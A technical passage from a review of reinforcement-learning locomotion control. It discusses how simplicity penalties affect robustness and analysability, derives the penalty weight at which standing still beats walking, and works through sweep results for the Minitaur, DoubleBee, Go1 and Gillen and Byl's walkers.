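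### Noise, lost sensors and altered bodies

If a policy's actions vary little with the state, an error in the sensed state cannot change them much. This insensitivity is a weakness when something actually pushes the robot, because the policy then has to respond.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, show both effects with a policy that ignores the state completely. Each joint $i$ follows

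$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the desired joint position and the phase $\theta_i$ advances at one rate in the first half of the cycle and another in the second. Training sets only a dozen or so numbers. A conventional controller then turns the desired positions into torques, so some feedback remains at the joints. Sensor noise and sensor failure had no effect on these policies, while SAC's returns fell quickly. Random pushes did lower the simple policies' returns, and the policies had no way to recover from a fall.

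Raffin and colleagues also tried both kinds of policy on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints. SAC's policy ran at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but at only 0.04 on the robot, because its rapidly changing commands made the legs jerk. The sine-wave policy was a third slower in simulation, at 0.55 metres per second, but nine times as fast on the robot, at 0.36. Training can also reduce sensitivity without a simplicity term. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor while training SAC in simulation, the policy learned to disregard that sensor.

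Eysenbach and colleagues tested RPC by deleting observations at random and letting the policy act on its predicted codes instead. With no observations missing, RPC and its rivals performed similarly, but RPC kept more of its return as the gaps became more frequent. They also proved that a policy working entirely from predictions loses at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

compared with the same policy using its sensors, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information budget for the whole episode. Once $C$ reaches 2, the bound allows a loss as large as the highest possible return. A policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation gets there after about ten observations, so the bound guarantees little for a walker.

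In other tests, Eysenbach and colleagues disturbed a simulated four-legged figure in whatever way would hurt its return most. The figure flipped over under policies that used three or more bits per observation but stayed upright under those that used fewer. Compressed policies also coped better with heavier bodies and slippery ground. Showing this required much larger changes than earlier studies had used, because ordinarily trained policies already coped with the smaller ones.

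Saanum and colleagues added random noise to every observation on seven of their tasks. LZ-SAC had the highest return at every noise level, which they attribute partly to robustness. But under heavy noise it kept only 28 per cent of its noise-free return, while SAC kept 30 per cent. LZ-SAC's lead under noise therefore seems to carry over from its lead without noise. SPAC and MIRACLE lost smaller shares of their returns, but they started from lower returns.

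You et al. measured the same kind of loss on their six tasks. The table gives the percentage of its undisturbed return that each method kept under the largest disturbances.

| Disturbance | SAC | LZ-SAC | RPC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass halved | 69.7 | 66.0 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Body mass raised by half | 73.2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Noise in actions | 89.1 | 68.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| Noise in observations | 77.7 | 73.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |

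RPC and TERL kept four to seven percentage points more than SAC when the body's mass changed, but only one or two more under noise. LZ-SAC did worse than SAC in three of the four tests.

A policy can also lose little return after a disturbance because its return was already low. Wu and Sims trained agents on 20 mazes in succession, with 100 episodes in each, and compared returns just before and just after every change of maze. They tested 51 weights on the mutual-information penalty, with 50 seeds for each. Raising the weight made the drop smaller but steadily lowered the return agents reached by the end of each maze. At high weights, returns sometimes rose after a change, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents learning so slowly that they were still improving when the maze changed.

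### Easier analysis

Gillen and Byl tested on their simulated hopper whether low-dimensional motion makes a controller easier to analyse. They trained hoppers with the ordinary reward, then trained copies for another 250 rounds with the return divided by mesh dimension. They repeated both procedures with slight noise in the states and actions, using ten seeds in each condition. For every hopper, they simulated 25 different pushes at the top of each hop and counted the boxes of states the hopper could reach.

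| Training | Boxes of side 0.4 | Boxes of side 0.2 | Boxes of side 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 65 | 289 | 2,975 |
| Ordinary reward, noise | 41 | 232 | 2,133 |
| Dimension term | 26 | 68 | 684 |
| Dimension term, noise | 15 | 45 | 297 |

At the finest box size, the dimension term cut the average count from 2,975 to 684, and noise in training brought it down to 297. Extra training could explain some of the drop, since Gillen and Byl do not report giving the ordinary hoppers another 250 rounds.

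Estimating how long a hopper stays upright takes less computation when there are fewer boxes. The boxes serve as the states of a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. One more state represents a fallen hopper, and the chain never leaves it. If 3 of the 25 pushes send the hopper from box $i$ to box $j$, the chain makes that move with probability 3/25. A matrix $T$ holds these probabilities.

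The largest eigenvalue of $T$ is always 1 and belongs to the fallen state. Call the next largest $\rho$. After the first few hops, the chance of surviving each further hop settles at about $\rho$, so when $\rho$ is close to 1,

$$\text{mean number of hops before a fall} \approx \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

A value of 0.99, for instance, gives 100 hops.

Filling in the matrix takes one simulated hop for every push from every box. At a box size of 0.1, that is about 74,000 hops for the average ordinary hopper and 7,400 for the average one trained with both noise and the dimension term. Smaller boxes make the estimate more accurate, but the number of hops grows quickly. For the best hoppers trained with noise but without the term, the reachable states had a dimension of 3.83, so halving the box size multiplies the number of boxes by about 14. With the term, the dimension was 3.16 and the number of boxes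 grows by a factor of about 9. Gillen and Byl stopped at a box size of 0.02 for the ordinary hopper because the number of boxes was growing too large, but they could go down to 0.005 for the one trained with both noise and the term.

The estimate was still too high. For the low-dimension hopper, the largest matrix Gillen and Byl used for this purpose gave an average of 110 hops before a fall, while 2,500 direct simulations averaged 85. The standard error of the simulated average is only 1.6 hops, so chance does not explain the difference, although the estimate got closer as the boxes shrank. Direct simulation is better for a robot that falls this often. The matrix is more useful for robots that hardly ever fall, and Gillen and Byl cite earlier work that used it to estimate averages as high as $10^{15}$ steps before a fall. The matrix also located the hopper's weak point, a cluster of states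 where 99 per cent of falls began.

Gillen and Byl found that a policy trained with the dimension term takes less computation to check, which is valuable even if the check finds that the policy is unsafe. They did not compare how often the two kinds of hopper fall.

### When good solutions are regular

An *inductive bias* is a learning method's preference, before any training data, for some solutions over others. Saanum and colleagues argue that a bias towards simplicity is good for control because running and walking repeat the same movements. If the best gaits are regular, a preference for regularity narrows the search without excluding them.

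In one test, an agent chose the first 15 actions of an episode, and the rest were generated from the simplicity measure alone, without observing the state again. With LZ4, this meant favouring whichever next action added least to the compressed sequence. LZ4 did nearly as well as SPAC's trained predictor on the cheetah and walker running tasks. On the fish task, random actions beat SPAC's predictor until it had 25 actions to start from.

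The sine-wave policies of Raffin and colleagues beat SAC on the swimmer, a snake-like figure, by 356 points to 240. They scored lower than SAC on the walker (1,508 to 3,192) and the half-cheetah (2,400 to 10,538), and up to 1,000 of their walker points may be survival bonus. A fixed rhythm is enough to move these bodies forward, but the fastest simulated gaits need a policy that reacts to the state.

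The bias towards simplicity should hurt performance on tasks that depend on fine reactions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example using SAC's bonus for random actions, which Saanum and colleagues treat as a simplicity term because it keeps every action close to one fixed, uniform distribution. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the agent picks again and earns 1 point if the second number is within 0.1 of zero, but loses 20 otherwise. A positive number leads to a bad state, where every choice loses 1 point.

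Spreading actions evenly over an interval of width $w$ earns a bonus of $\lambda \ln w$. Ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, the two states are worth approximately

$$\text{good: } 1 + \lambda\ln 0.2, \qquad \text{bad: } -1 + \lambda\ln 2.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the weight that Zhang and colleagues used, these come to −0.61 and −0.31, so the objective favours the bad state. SAC learned to go there, while PPO, a common training method they ran without this bonus for comparison, chose correctly. The preference reverses when $\lambda$ is below about 0.87, so the harm depends on the weight as well as the task. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated four-rotor drone. SAC learned to follow a path under simplified physics, but under realistic physics it always failed, while PPO could succeed.

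A penalty on mutual information also discourages precise reactions, unless the agent takes the same precise action all the time. Agents may still react precisely where mistakes would lose enough reward. In Wu and Sims's mazes, for example, agents kept reacting to the state beside holes and cliffs. An agent may instead avoid situations that require quick reactions. In a driving simulator, Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded cars for speed and penalised crashes, and their compressed policies overtook less often. In a version without overtaking, the compressed policy stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, which may be desirable on a road but would be a disadvantage in a race.

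Some tasks reward unpredictability. You et al. give the example of poker, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Serfilippi et al. want a complexity term to steady exploration, and they reject predictable dynamics as a goal even for control. They contrast their method with that of Young and Pugeault (2024), who penalise policies under which small differences in the starting state grow into large ones.

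An engineer can check with little computation whether a movement task has a regular solution. Raffin and colleagues trained their sine-wave policy for a million steps in two minutes on an ordinary processor. If such a policy comes close to the required performance, a preference for regular motion is unlikely to exclude good solutions.

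## Setting the penalty weight and finding where doing nothing wins

Once an engineer has picked a cost $C$ to penalise, the weight $\lambda$ in the objective $R-\lambda C$ has to be large enough to change the behaviour but small enough that standing still doesn't become the best policy. The weight at which standing still becomes best depends only on the returns and costs of the policies being compared, so an engineer with one working controller can estimate it before running a long series of experiments.

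### The threshold for a subtracted penalty

Let the do-nothing policy have return $R_0$ and cost $C_0$, and let a working policy have a higher return $R_1$ and a higher cost $C_1$. Doing nothing scores better when

$$R_0-\lambda C_0 > R_1-\lambda C_1 .$$

Collecting the costs on one side gives $\lambda(C_1-C_0) > R_1-R_0$. Since $C_1-C_0$ is positive, this is the same as

$$\lambda > \frac{R_1-R_0}{C_1-C_0}.$$

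The right-hand side is the working policy's extra return per unit of extra cost. On a graph of return against cost, it is the slope of the line from the do-nothing policy to the working one. Every working policy has its own threshold, and doing nothing is the best policy overall only when $\lambda$ is above all of them. A threshold computed from one known gait is therefore a lower limit on the $\lambda$ at which doing nothing wins, because an undiscovered, lower-cost gait could have a higher threshold.

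Suppose the two-legged walker, with its survival bonus of 1 point per step, walks at two metres per second for 1,000 steps with full torque at all six hinges. Then $R_1=3{,}000$ and, with squared torque as the penalty, $C_1=6{,}000$. If it holds still for the same number of steps with torques of 0.2, $R_0=1{,}000$ and $C_0=240$. Holding still therefore scores higher when the penalty weight exceeds $2{,}000/5{,}760\approx 0.35$, about 350 times the standard weight of 0.001.

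Both walkers collect the survival bonus in full, so it cancels in $R_1-R_0$ and does not affect this threshold. (It does not cancel in the dividing form, $R/D$.) The bonus lowers the threshold if the moving walker is more likely to fall. If that walker falls halfway through, its return is 1,500 and its unweighted penalty is 3,000, and the threshold drops to about 0.18. Without the bonus, the same fall would give a threshold of about 0.36.

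Rewards for good posture can also raise $R_0$. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained DoubleBee, a robot that balances on two wheels and uses two tilting propellers to help it over steps. A robot that made no progress still collected about 9 points per control step, mostly for its posture and its use of the propellers, or about 5,400 points over a full episode of 600 steps. Reaching the goal earned a basic reward of only 1,000 points and ended the episode. Li and colleagues therefore added 9 points to the goal reward for every step remaining, so that finishing early would not reduce the robot's total reward.

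At very high weights, a walker can score higher by falling over than by standing still. The motionless walker's total score is $1{,}000-240\lambda$, which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.2, while a walker that falls immediately ends its episode with a score near zero.

### The Minitaur with a fixed weight

Bohez and colleagues report enough numbers to test the formula on a trained robot. Their simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, crosses rough, randomly generated ground in 30-second episodes. Its reward is speed in metres per second, and the main penalty is on motor power in watts. The table gives averages over four training runs per weight, with 100 test episodes each. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

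| $\lambda$ | Speed (m/s) | Power (W) | Speed − $\lambda$ × power | Same score for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 55 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 775 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 1,557 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 1,656 | 1.07 | −0.01 |

At the three lower weights, the robot reached the end of the course before time ran out. Its speed could hardly rise further, so raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.001 halved its power use without reducing its task performance. Tripling the weight to 0.003 made the robot stop moving altogether.

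For the running gait at $\lambda=0.001$ and the standing robot, the threshold is

$$\frac{1.25-0}{775-55}\approx 0.0017,$$

which lies between the weight at which the robot ran and the weight at which it stood. At $\lambda=0.003$ that running gait would have scored −1.08, far below standing still.

But slower gaits would have beaten standing at $\lambda=0.003$. Using a training method that sets a minimum speed instead of a weight, Bohez and colleagues got the same robot to walk at 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts. The threshold for that gait is $0.55/(143-55)\approx 0.006$. At $\lambda=0.003$ it would have scored 0.12, compared with −0.16 for standing. One of their gaits trained with a fixed weight, at 0.36 metres per second and 155 watts, would also have beaten standing.

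The objective at $\lambda=0.003$ probably favoured a moderate walk, but training failed to find it. The comparison is not exact because training also penalised the robot when its legs hit its body, and the published wattages may not include that penalty.

A likely reason is that the threshold is much lower for a robot that has barely learned to move. Bohez and colleagues' policies started at zero speed. Suppose an early policy uses 300 watts to thrash about and moves forward at 0.1 metres per second. Its threshold is only about 0.0004, so at $\lambda=0.003$ it scores worse than keeping still. Training then reduces the thrashing before it can develop into a gait.

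Bohez and colleagues also tried capping the reward at a target speed, so that going faster earned nothing extra. The next table gives the speeds each weight produced. Its last column gives the threshold for the gait that the minimum-speed method found for the same target, assuming that gait earned the full capped reward at every step. If its speed ever dipped below the target, the true threshold would be lower.

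| Target (m/s) | $\lambda=0.003$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.0003$ | $\lambda=0.0001$ | Threshold for a known gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0076 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.0051 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.0061 |

At $\lambda=0.003$, the robot stood still at every target speed. For a target of 0.1, standing still may have been optimal, since the whole task was worth only 0.1 points per step. For targets of 0.3 and above, much better gaits existed. At low penalty weights, the robot overshot its target. Bohez and colleagues explain that going faster than necessary makes the speed less likely to dip below the cap, and a small penalty gives little reason to avoid the extra effort.

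Capping the reward made moderate speeds reachable. With uncapped reward, none of the penalty weights Bohez and colleagues tried produced a speed between zero and 1.24 metres per second.

### Why behaviour can jump instead of fading

Poor training is one way to get a sudden stop. The weighted sum can produce one even if training works perfectly. Suppose that a robot has three policies available:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score |
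|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk slowly | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.4-0.5\lambda$ |
| Sprint | 1 | 1 | $1-\lambda$ |

Walking slowly beats standing when $\lambda$ is below 0.8. It beats sprinting when $0.4-0.5\lambda > 1-\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above 1.2. No weight satisfies both conditions, so walking slowly is never the best policy. Sprinting is best until $\lambda$ reaches 1, and standing is best beyond that. If walking slowly earned 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would win for every weight between 0.8 and 1.2, and raising the weight would make the robot slow down before it stopped.

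The slow walk loses because it lies below the straight line from standing to sprinting. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it well known that weighted-sum methods cannot identify solutions off the convex hull, the outline that a taut string around the points would follow. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, studied this weakness with a standard test in which a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or spend more steps reaching a larger one. Every treasure is on the Pareto front, but the front sags below the straight line between its ends. They trained agents with 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1, and found that the results of weighting methods depended heavily on the front's shape and favoured some regions of it. On a front that sags along its whole length, an exact optimiser would always fetch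 either the nearest treasure or the farthest.

One objection to the argument is that a controller may act at random. An engineer could toss a coin before each episode and make the robot sprint on heads and stand on tails. The return and cost would then both average 0.5, which beats the slow walk's return of 0.4 at the same cost. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the front has no dents if such mixtures are allowed. Their result covers long-run averages in systems with finitely many states and actions. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight edges. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners act differently in just one state.

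A controller can reach any point on an edge by randomising in that one state. Let policies A and B be the two corners, and let $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ be how often each of them visits the state where they differ. To give A a share $b$ of the running time, the controller should take A's action on a fraction

$$\frac{b\,\nu_A}{b\,\nu_A+(1-b)\,\nu_B}$$

of its visits to that state. If A comes back to the state every 10 steps and B every 2.5 steps, an even split of the time needs A's action on only 20 per cent of visits, because each choice of A lasts four times as long.

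*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise proves that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on this property to justify using them for robots. But a weighted sum can reach a point on an edge only when the corners at its two ends tie. At $\lambda=1$, standing, sprinting and every mixture of the two have the same score. At any other weight one of the corners scores highest, so the optimum still jumps as the weight passes 1. A mixture also wouldn't suit an engineer who wants a slow walk, because the robot might stand still on half its runs and sprint on the other half.

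Dents can remain in practice because learned controllers may not be able to mix policies in this way. According to *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025), the set of policies that a neural network can represent is often highly non-convex, so a blend of two policies in the set may fall outside it. For example, a policy that draws each torque from a single bell curve cannot assign half its probability to a sprinter's torque and half to a stander's.

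Letting the computer choose $\lambda$ does not help either. Korshunova describes a training problem with a dented front where the computer adjusted $\lambda$ to satisfy a fixed limit on one of the losses. Some runs ended with solutions that were off the front and violated the limit, because the method was still optimising a weighted sum.

As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases, a robot may slow down gradually or stop abruptly, depending on how the penalty rises with speed. Suppose that moving at speed $v$ earns a return of $v$ and incurs a penalty of $v^2$. The best speed maximises $v-\lambda v^2$, which gives $v=1/(2\lambda)$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the speed, but the robot never stops completely. If the penalty is $v$ instead, the score is $(1-\lambda)v$, so the robot moves as fast as it can when $\lambda<1$ and stands still when $\lambda>1$.

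Legged movement may combine the two patterns, because stepping at all takes some effort. Let moving cost $0.25+v^2$ and standing cost nothing. The best moving speed is still $1/(2\lambda)$, but its score is now

$$\frac{1}{4\lambda}-\frac{\lambda}{4},$$

which is positive only when $\lambda<1$. As the weight rises to 1, the robot slows smoothly to a speed of 0.5, then stops. The speeds below 0.5 are in a dent.

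The Minitaur's front does not appear to have such a dent between standing and sprinting. Its walk, at 0.55 metres per second and 143 watts, beats standing below a weight of about 0.006. It beats the run, at 1.25 metres per second and 775 watts, above $(1.25-0.55)/(775-143)\approx 0.0011$. Between these weights the walk should win, as in the three-policy example with a return of 0.6. The jump from 1.25 metres per second to zero therefore looks like a failure of training.

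### Sweeps on other robots and tasks

Engineers usually choose a weight by running a *sweep*, which means training the same system at several weights and comparing the results. Peri and colleagues swept the penalty on summed torque for several simulated robots, using weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and three seeds for each. When their most complicated robot, a dog with 38 actuators, had to run, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar returns with different torques, so torque could be reduced somewhat with little loss of return. At 0.1, the dog crawled and its return was low, but the same weight worked well when the task was to walk.

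Crawling is an intermediate outcome in which the dog still moved but no longer did the task. The difference between the two tasks also fits the threshold formula. Tasks in this benchmark give at most 1 point per step, whether the dog has to walk or run. At $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty subtracts one point for every ten units of summed torque, so it cancels the full reward sooner in the task that needs more torque.

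Peri and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid sat equally well and equally economically with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1. On the humanoid's walking and running tasks, policies trained at 0.1, the weight that ruined the dog's run, learned faster than those trained on the benchmark's own reward.

Li and colleagues designed their DoubleBee sweep to separate the effect of the penalty weight from differences in initial skill. They first trained the robot to climb without any energy penalty. They then started five further training runs of equal length from that controller, with weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the energy term. They tested the last ten saved versions of the controller from each run on steps 6 centimetres high, with 200 episodes per version.

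At a penalty weight of 0, the robot climbed at least one step in 52.6 per cent of episodes. This fell to 39.8 per cent at weight 4, stayed about the same at 6, and fell to 11.8 per cent at 8. Energy use fell more evenly. In episodes where the robot climbed exactly one step, it used an average of 740 joules at weight 0, 658 at weight 4 and 505 at weight 8. Raising the weight from 0 to 4 cut energy by 11 per cent and successful climbs by about a quarter, while raising it from 4 to 8 cut energy by another 23 per cent and climbs by 70 per cent.

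The decline therefore had a flat stretch followed by a steep drop. Li and colleagues trained only one controller per weight, so the flat stretch might look different with other seeds. They compared energy only between episodes with the same number of steps climbed, because otherwise a robot that hardly climbs would look efficient. This comparison may still be biased, since the few episodes that succeed at weight 8 could be the easy ones.

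Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, trained one policy for the Go1, a four-legged robot, to follow commanded speeds, and tested it in simulation at up to 2.5 metres per second. A weight of 0.5 on the energy term saved little energy, while a weight of 1 saved a good deal and kept the robot moving. At a weight of 1.5, the robot stopped whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second.

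Their speed reward makes slowing down unattractive. For an actual speed $v$ and a command $\hat v$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-\hat v)^2}{0.25}\right).$$

When the commanded speed is 2 metres per second, a robot earns 1 point for moving at 2 metres per second, 0.37 for 1.5 and only 0.02 for 1. Moving at half speed loses nearly the whole reward, so the robot does better by either keeping up with the command or standing still than by moving at a speed in between.

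The energy term is a bonus between 0 and 1, which falls as the robot spends more joules per metre. A robot whose joints are motionless gets the full bonus if its body drifts at all. (At exactly zero speed the formula divides zero by zero.) Call the bonus for running $e$. Leaving aside Liang and colleagues' auxiliary penalties, a robot that follows its command perfectly scores $1+\lambda e$, plus a turning reward that a standing robot also gets, while standing scores about $\lambda$. Standing wins when

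$$\lambda > \frac{1}{1-e}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, standing still cannot earn a higher return than running, however much energy running takes. At $\lambda=1.5$, it does if $e$ is below one third, which means running uses more than about 1,100 joules per metre. Errors in following the command reduce the return from running, and the auxiliary penalties can reduce it further, so the real robot may stop running at an energy consumption below this threshold.

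In Wu and Sims's two mazes, policies became simpler and returns fell gradually as the penalty weight rose, with no single weight standing out as best. Wu and Sims raised the weight on mutual information between state and action from 0 to 5, trained 50 agents at each value for 1,000 episodes and tested each agent for another 100. In one maze the agent gains 10 points at the goal and loses 10 in a hole, and in the other it loses 100 for stepping off a cliff. In both mazes it also loses a point for every step.

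A small example shows why this cost can produce a smooth decline. Imagine two equally common situations. In one of them, going left earns a point and going right earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Because both directions are equally common overall, the best policy under the mutual-information penalty picks the rewarded direction with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\lambda}},$$

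where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The probability is 0.99 at $\lambda=0.2$, 0.73 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.55 at $\lambda=5$. It approaches a coin toss but never reaches it. Randomness lets the agent react a little less each time the weight goes up, whereas a legged robot cannot take half a step and stay balanced. The mazes also give no reward for staying alive, so an agent that ignores its surroundings keeps losing a point per step.

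### Choosing which weights to test

A sweep should start with a run at zero weight, trained for as long as the others. Li and colleagues gave their zero-weight controller the same further training as the penalised ones, so the extra training cannot explain the loss of reliability. However, zero is not always a safe fallback. The policy that Peri and colleagues trained without a torque penalty performed about as well as the others in simulation, but on the real Go2 it took large jumps and could not complete a 3.7-metre walk.

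The sweep should also include the do-nothing policy's $R_0$ and $C_0$, which the engineer should have measured before training. The engineer can calculate a first threshold from one working controller from the zero-weight run, then place the other weights on both sides of it. This estimate will usually be low, because a controller trained without a penalty wastes effort. For example, the Minitaur's running gait at $\lambda=0.0001$ has a threshold of about 0.0008, which is half the threshold of the gait at $\lambda=0.001$ and an eighth of the moderate walk's. The engineer should recalculate the threshold whenever training produces a gait that uses less effort.

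Widely spaced weights can miss the useful range. Peri and colleagues' dog ran at a weight of 0.01 and crawled at 0.1, and the threshold could lie anywhere in that tenfold gap. Once a coarse sweep has found a drop in performance, a few more runs inside the gap show whether the decline is gradual or abrupt. If it is abrupt, a weight just below the threshold is risky, because a slightly heavier robot or rougher floor raises $C_1$ and lowers the threshold.

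When a run ends with the robot standing still, the engineer can check whether the objective or the training caused it by rescoring the policies trained at lower weights. Their task returns and unweighted penalties have already been measured, so their scores at the higher weight only need to be calculated. If any of them scores higher than standing still, training missed a better policy, as probably happened with the Minitaur. Starting from a working controller, as Li and colleagues did, may then help. If standing still scores higher than all of them, the weight is probably too high, although an undiscovered gait could still do better.

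The results should show task performance in its own units, such as metres per second or steps climbed, next to the penalty. Combined scores can't be compared across weights, because the meaning of the score changes with $\lambda$. Efficiency figures can also hide failures. Liang and colleagues measured energy per metre, which is undefined for a robot that has stopped, so their curve for weight 1.5 ends at 1.9 metres per second. They explain the gap in the caption, but a reader who looked only at the plotted points would see an economical robot. The results should also list each seed separately, since an average can hide runs that collapsed.

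### Why a weight rarely suits another task

The threshold is the ratio of return to the penalised quantity, so it changes with the units of both. Measuring the Minitaur's power in kilowatts would turn its threshold of 0.0017 into 1.7. On the Go2, Peri and colleagues tuned the weight by hand to 0.0002, 500 times smaller than the 0.1 that worked for the walking dog. But the Go2's penalty was on squared torque and its task reward had a different scale, so the two weights don't show which robot had the stronger incentive to save energy.

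A harder task can need a different weight, even with the same robot and the same units. With the torque penalty at 0.0002, the Go2 drew 41 per cent less current when standing than it did under the factory controller. When walking, it drew about 9 per cent more, though the measurements varied by more than that.

Bohez and colleagues tested this by training single policies that received a target speed between 0 and 0.5 metres per second as an input. No fixed weight they tried suited both ends of that range. At $\lambda=0.001$, the Minitaur stayed within 0.02 metres per second of targets up to 0.3, but reached only 0.4 when the target was 0.5. At $\lambda=0.0003$, it reached 0.51 for the same target, but when the target was zero it kept walking at 0.17 metres per second and used 272 watts.

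Liang and colleagues report the same difficulty with penalties on power, where a weight usually works only for a narrow range of speeds. Following a fast command earns no more reward than following a slow one but takes more power, so the weight at which doing nothing wins falls as the commanded speed rises. They therefore divide power by speed before penalising it, and keep both the task reward and the energy term between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 then worked across the Go1's range of speeds, and the same weight worked on a simulated ANYmal-C, another four-legged robot. They describe the weight as not very sensitive, but their own sweep suggests a narrower margin, since a weight of 0.5 saved little energy and a weight of 1.5 stopped the robot at high commanded speeds.

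## A worked case: simulated walkers that learned to stand still

Gillen and Byl trained 20 two-legged walkers on return divided by mesh dimension, and 7 of them stopped walking and stood in place. The published averages are detailed enough to estimate whether standing was the best policy those walkers could have found or a worse one that training could not escape.

### The experiment

The experiment used three simulated figures, the half-cheetah, the one-legged hopper and the walker, and the random search of Mania and colleagues, known as Augmented Random Search (ARS). In each round the computer tested 50 random changes to the policy's table of multipliers. It kept the 20 changes whose better episode scored highest, then updated the table $M$ by

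$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{20\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(R_k^{+}-R_k^{-}\right)\delta_k .$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the direction of a change, $R_k^{+}$ and $R_k^{-}$ are the scores with that change added and subtracted, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of all 40 scores, and $\alpha=0.02$ sets the step size.

Gillen and Byl scored policies by their plain return for the first 750 rounds, then by the return divided by either the lower or the upper mesh dimension for another 250. They had first tried dividing from the start, when the policies were still random, and got very poor performance. They used ten seeds for each figure and each estimate. After training, they measured returns over normal episodes of 1,000 steps and dimensions over longer episodes of 10,000 steps.

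| Figure | Training score | Lower dimension | Upper dimension | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Return only | 2.31 | 7.34 | 5,469 |
| | Return / lower | 0.66 | 2.55 | 4,962 |
| | Return / upper | 1.06 | 2.83 | 4,432 |
| Hopper | Starting policies | 1.62 | 4.68 | 3,461 |
| | Return / lower | 1.13 | 3.54 | 2,941 |
| | Return / upper | 1.27 | 2.98 | 3,020 |
| Walker, all ten seeds | Return only | 2.13 | 4.62 | 3,758 |
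| | Return / lower | 1.04 | 4.45 | 3,034 |
| | Return / upper | 1.48 | 2.27 | 2,556 |
| Walker, walking seeds | Return / lower | 1.21 | 4.09 | 3,339 |
| | Return / upper | 1.89 | 3.10 | 3,359 |

Some of these dimensions are below 1 because the floor of 1 applied only to the training score.

Three walkers trained with the lower estimate stood still, as did four trained with the upper estimate. The walkers that kept walking earned about 11 per cent less reward than the starting average. Over all ten seeds, the loss was 19 per cent with the lower estimate and 32 per cent with the upper one. The 11 per cent figure may be slightly off as a measure of the reward lost to simpler walking, because it compares only the walkers that kept walking with all ten starting policies. The ones that stopped may have been unusually good or bad to begin with.

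Gillen and Byl called the lower returns "a more than acceptable trade" for motion that takes fewer boxes to describe. That judgment is reasonable for the walkers that still walked. Collapse matters less if the engineer can discard the failed runs, and in their companion paper on the hopper, Gillen and Byl describe running many ARS seeds and keeping the best as common practice. But the engineer has to choose by task return, because choosing by dimension would favour the walkers that stood still.

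The half-cheetah's dimension fell the most, and it kept running. The half-cheetah that ended up cycling through just five states seems to have had a gait that repeated inexactly about every five steps even before the dimension term was added. Gillen and Byl compare this kind of repetition to a signature, which is never quite the same twice. Five steps last a quarter of a second, according to the timing in the Farama Foundation's manual page, *Half Cheetah*.

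Some of the gains disappeared when Gillen and Byl added slight noise to the actions and observations of the trained policies. The half-cheetah's lower dimension was still lower than with return-only training, at 1.51 compared with 2.38. The hopper's was 1.67, no better than the 1.63 of its starting policies, although its upper dimension was still lower than theirs.

### Was standing still the best policy?

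Gillen and Byl do not report the standing walkers separately, but their averages imply rough figures. With the upper estimate, ten seeds averaged 2,556 points, or 25,560 in total. The six that walked averaged 3,359, or 20,154 in total. The four that stood therefore scored 5,406 between them, or about 1,350 each. By the same calculation, their upper dimension averaged about 1.0.

The table below applies this arithmetic to both estimates and divides the average return by the average dimension. Any dimension below 1 counts as 1, as it did in the training score.

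| Estimate used in training | Walking: return / dimension = score | Standing: return / dimension = score |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3,359 / 3.10 = 1,084 | 1,350 / 1.0 = about 1,350 |
| Lower | 3,339 / 1.21 = 2,760 | 2,320 / 1.0 = about 2,320 |

Standing scored higher than the average walk with the upper estimate, so the walkers that stopped had improved by the measure they were trained on. With the lower estimate, standing scored about 16 per cent less than walking, which suggests training got stuck at a worse policy.

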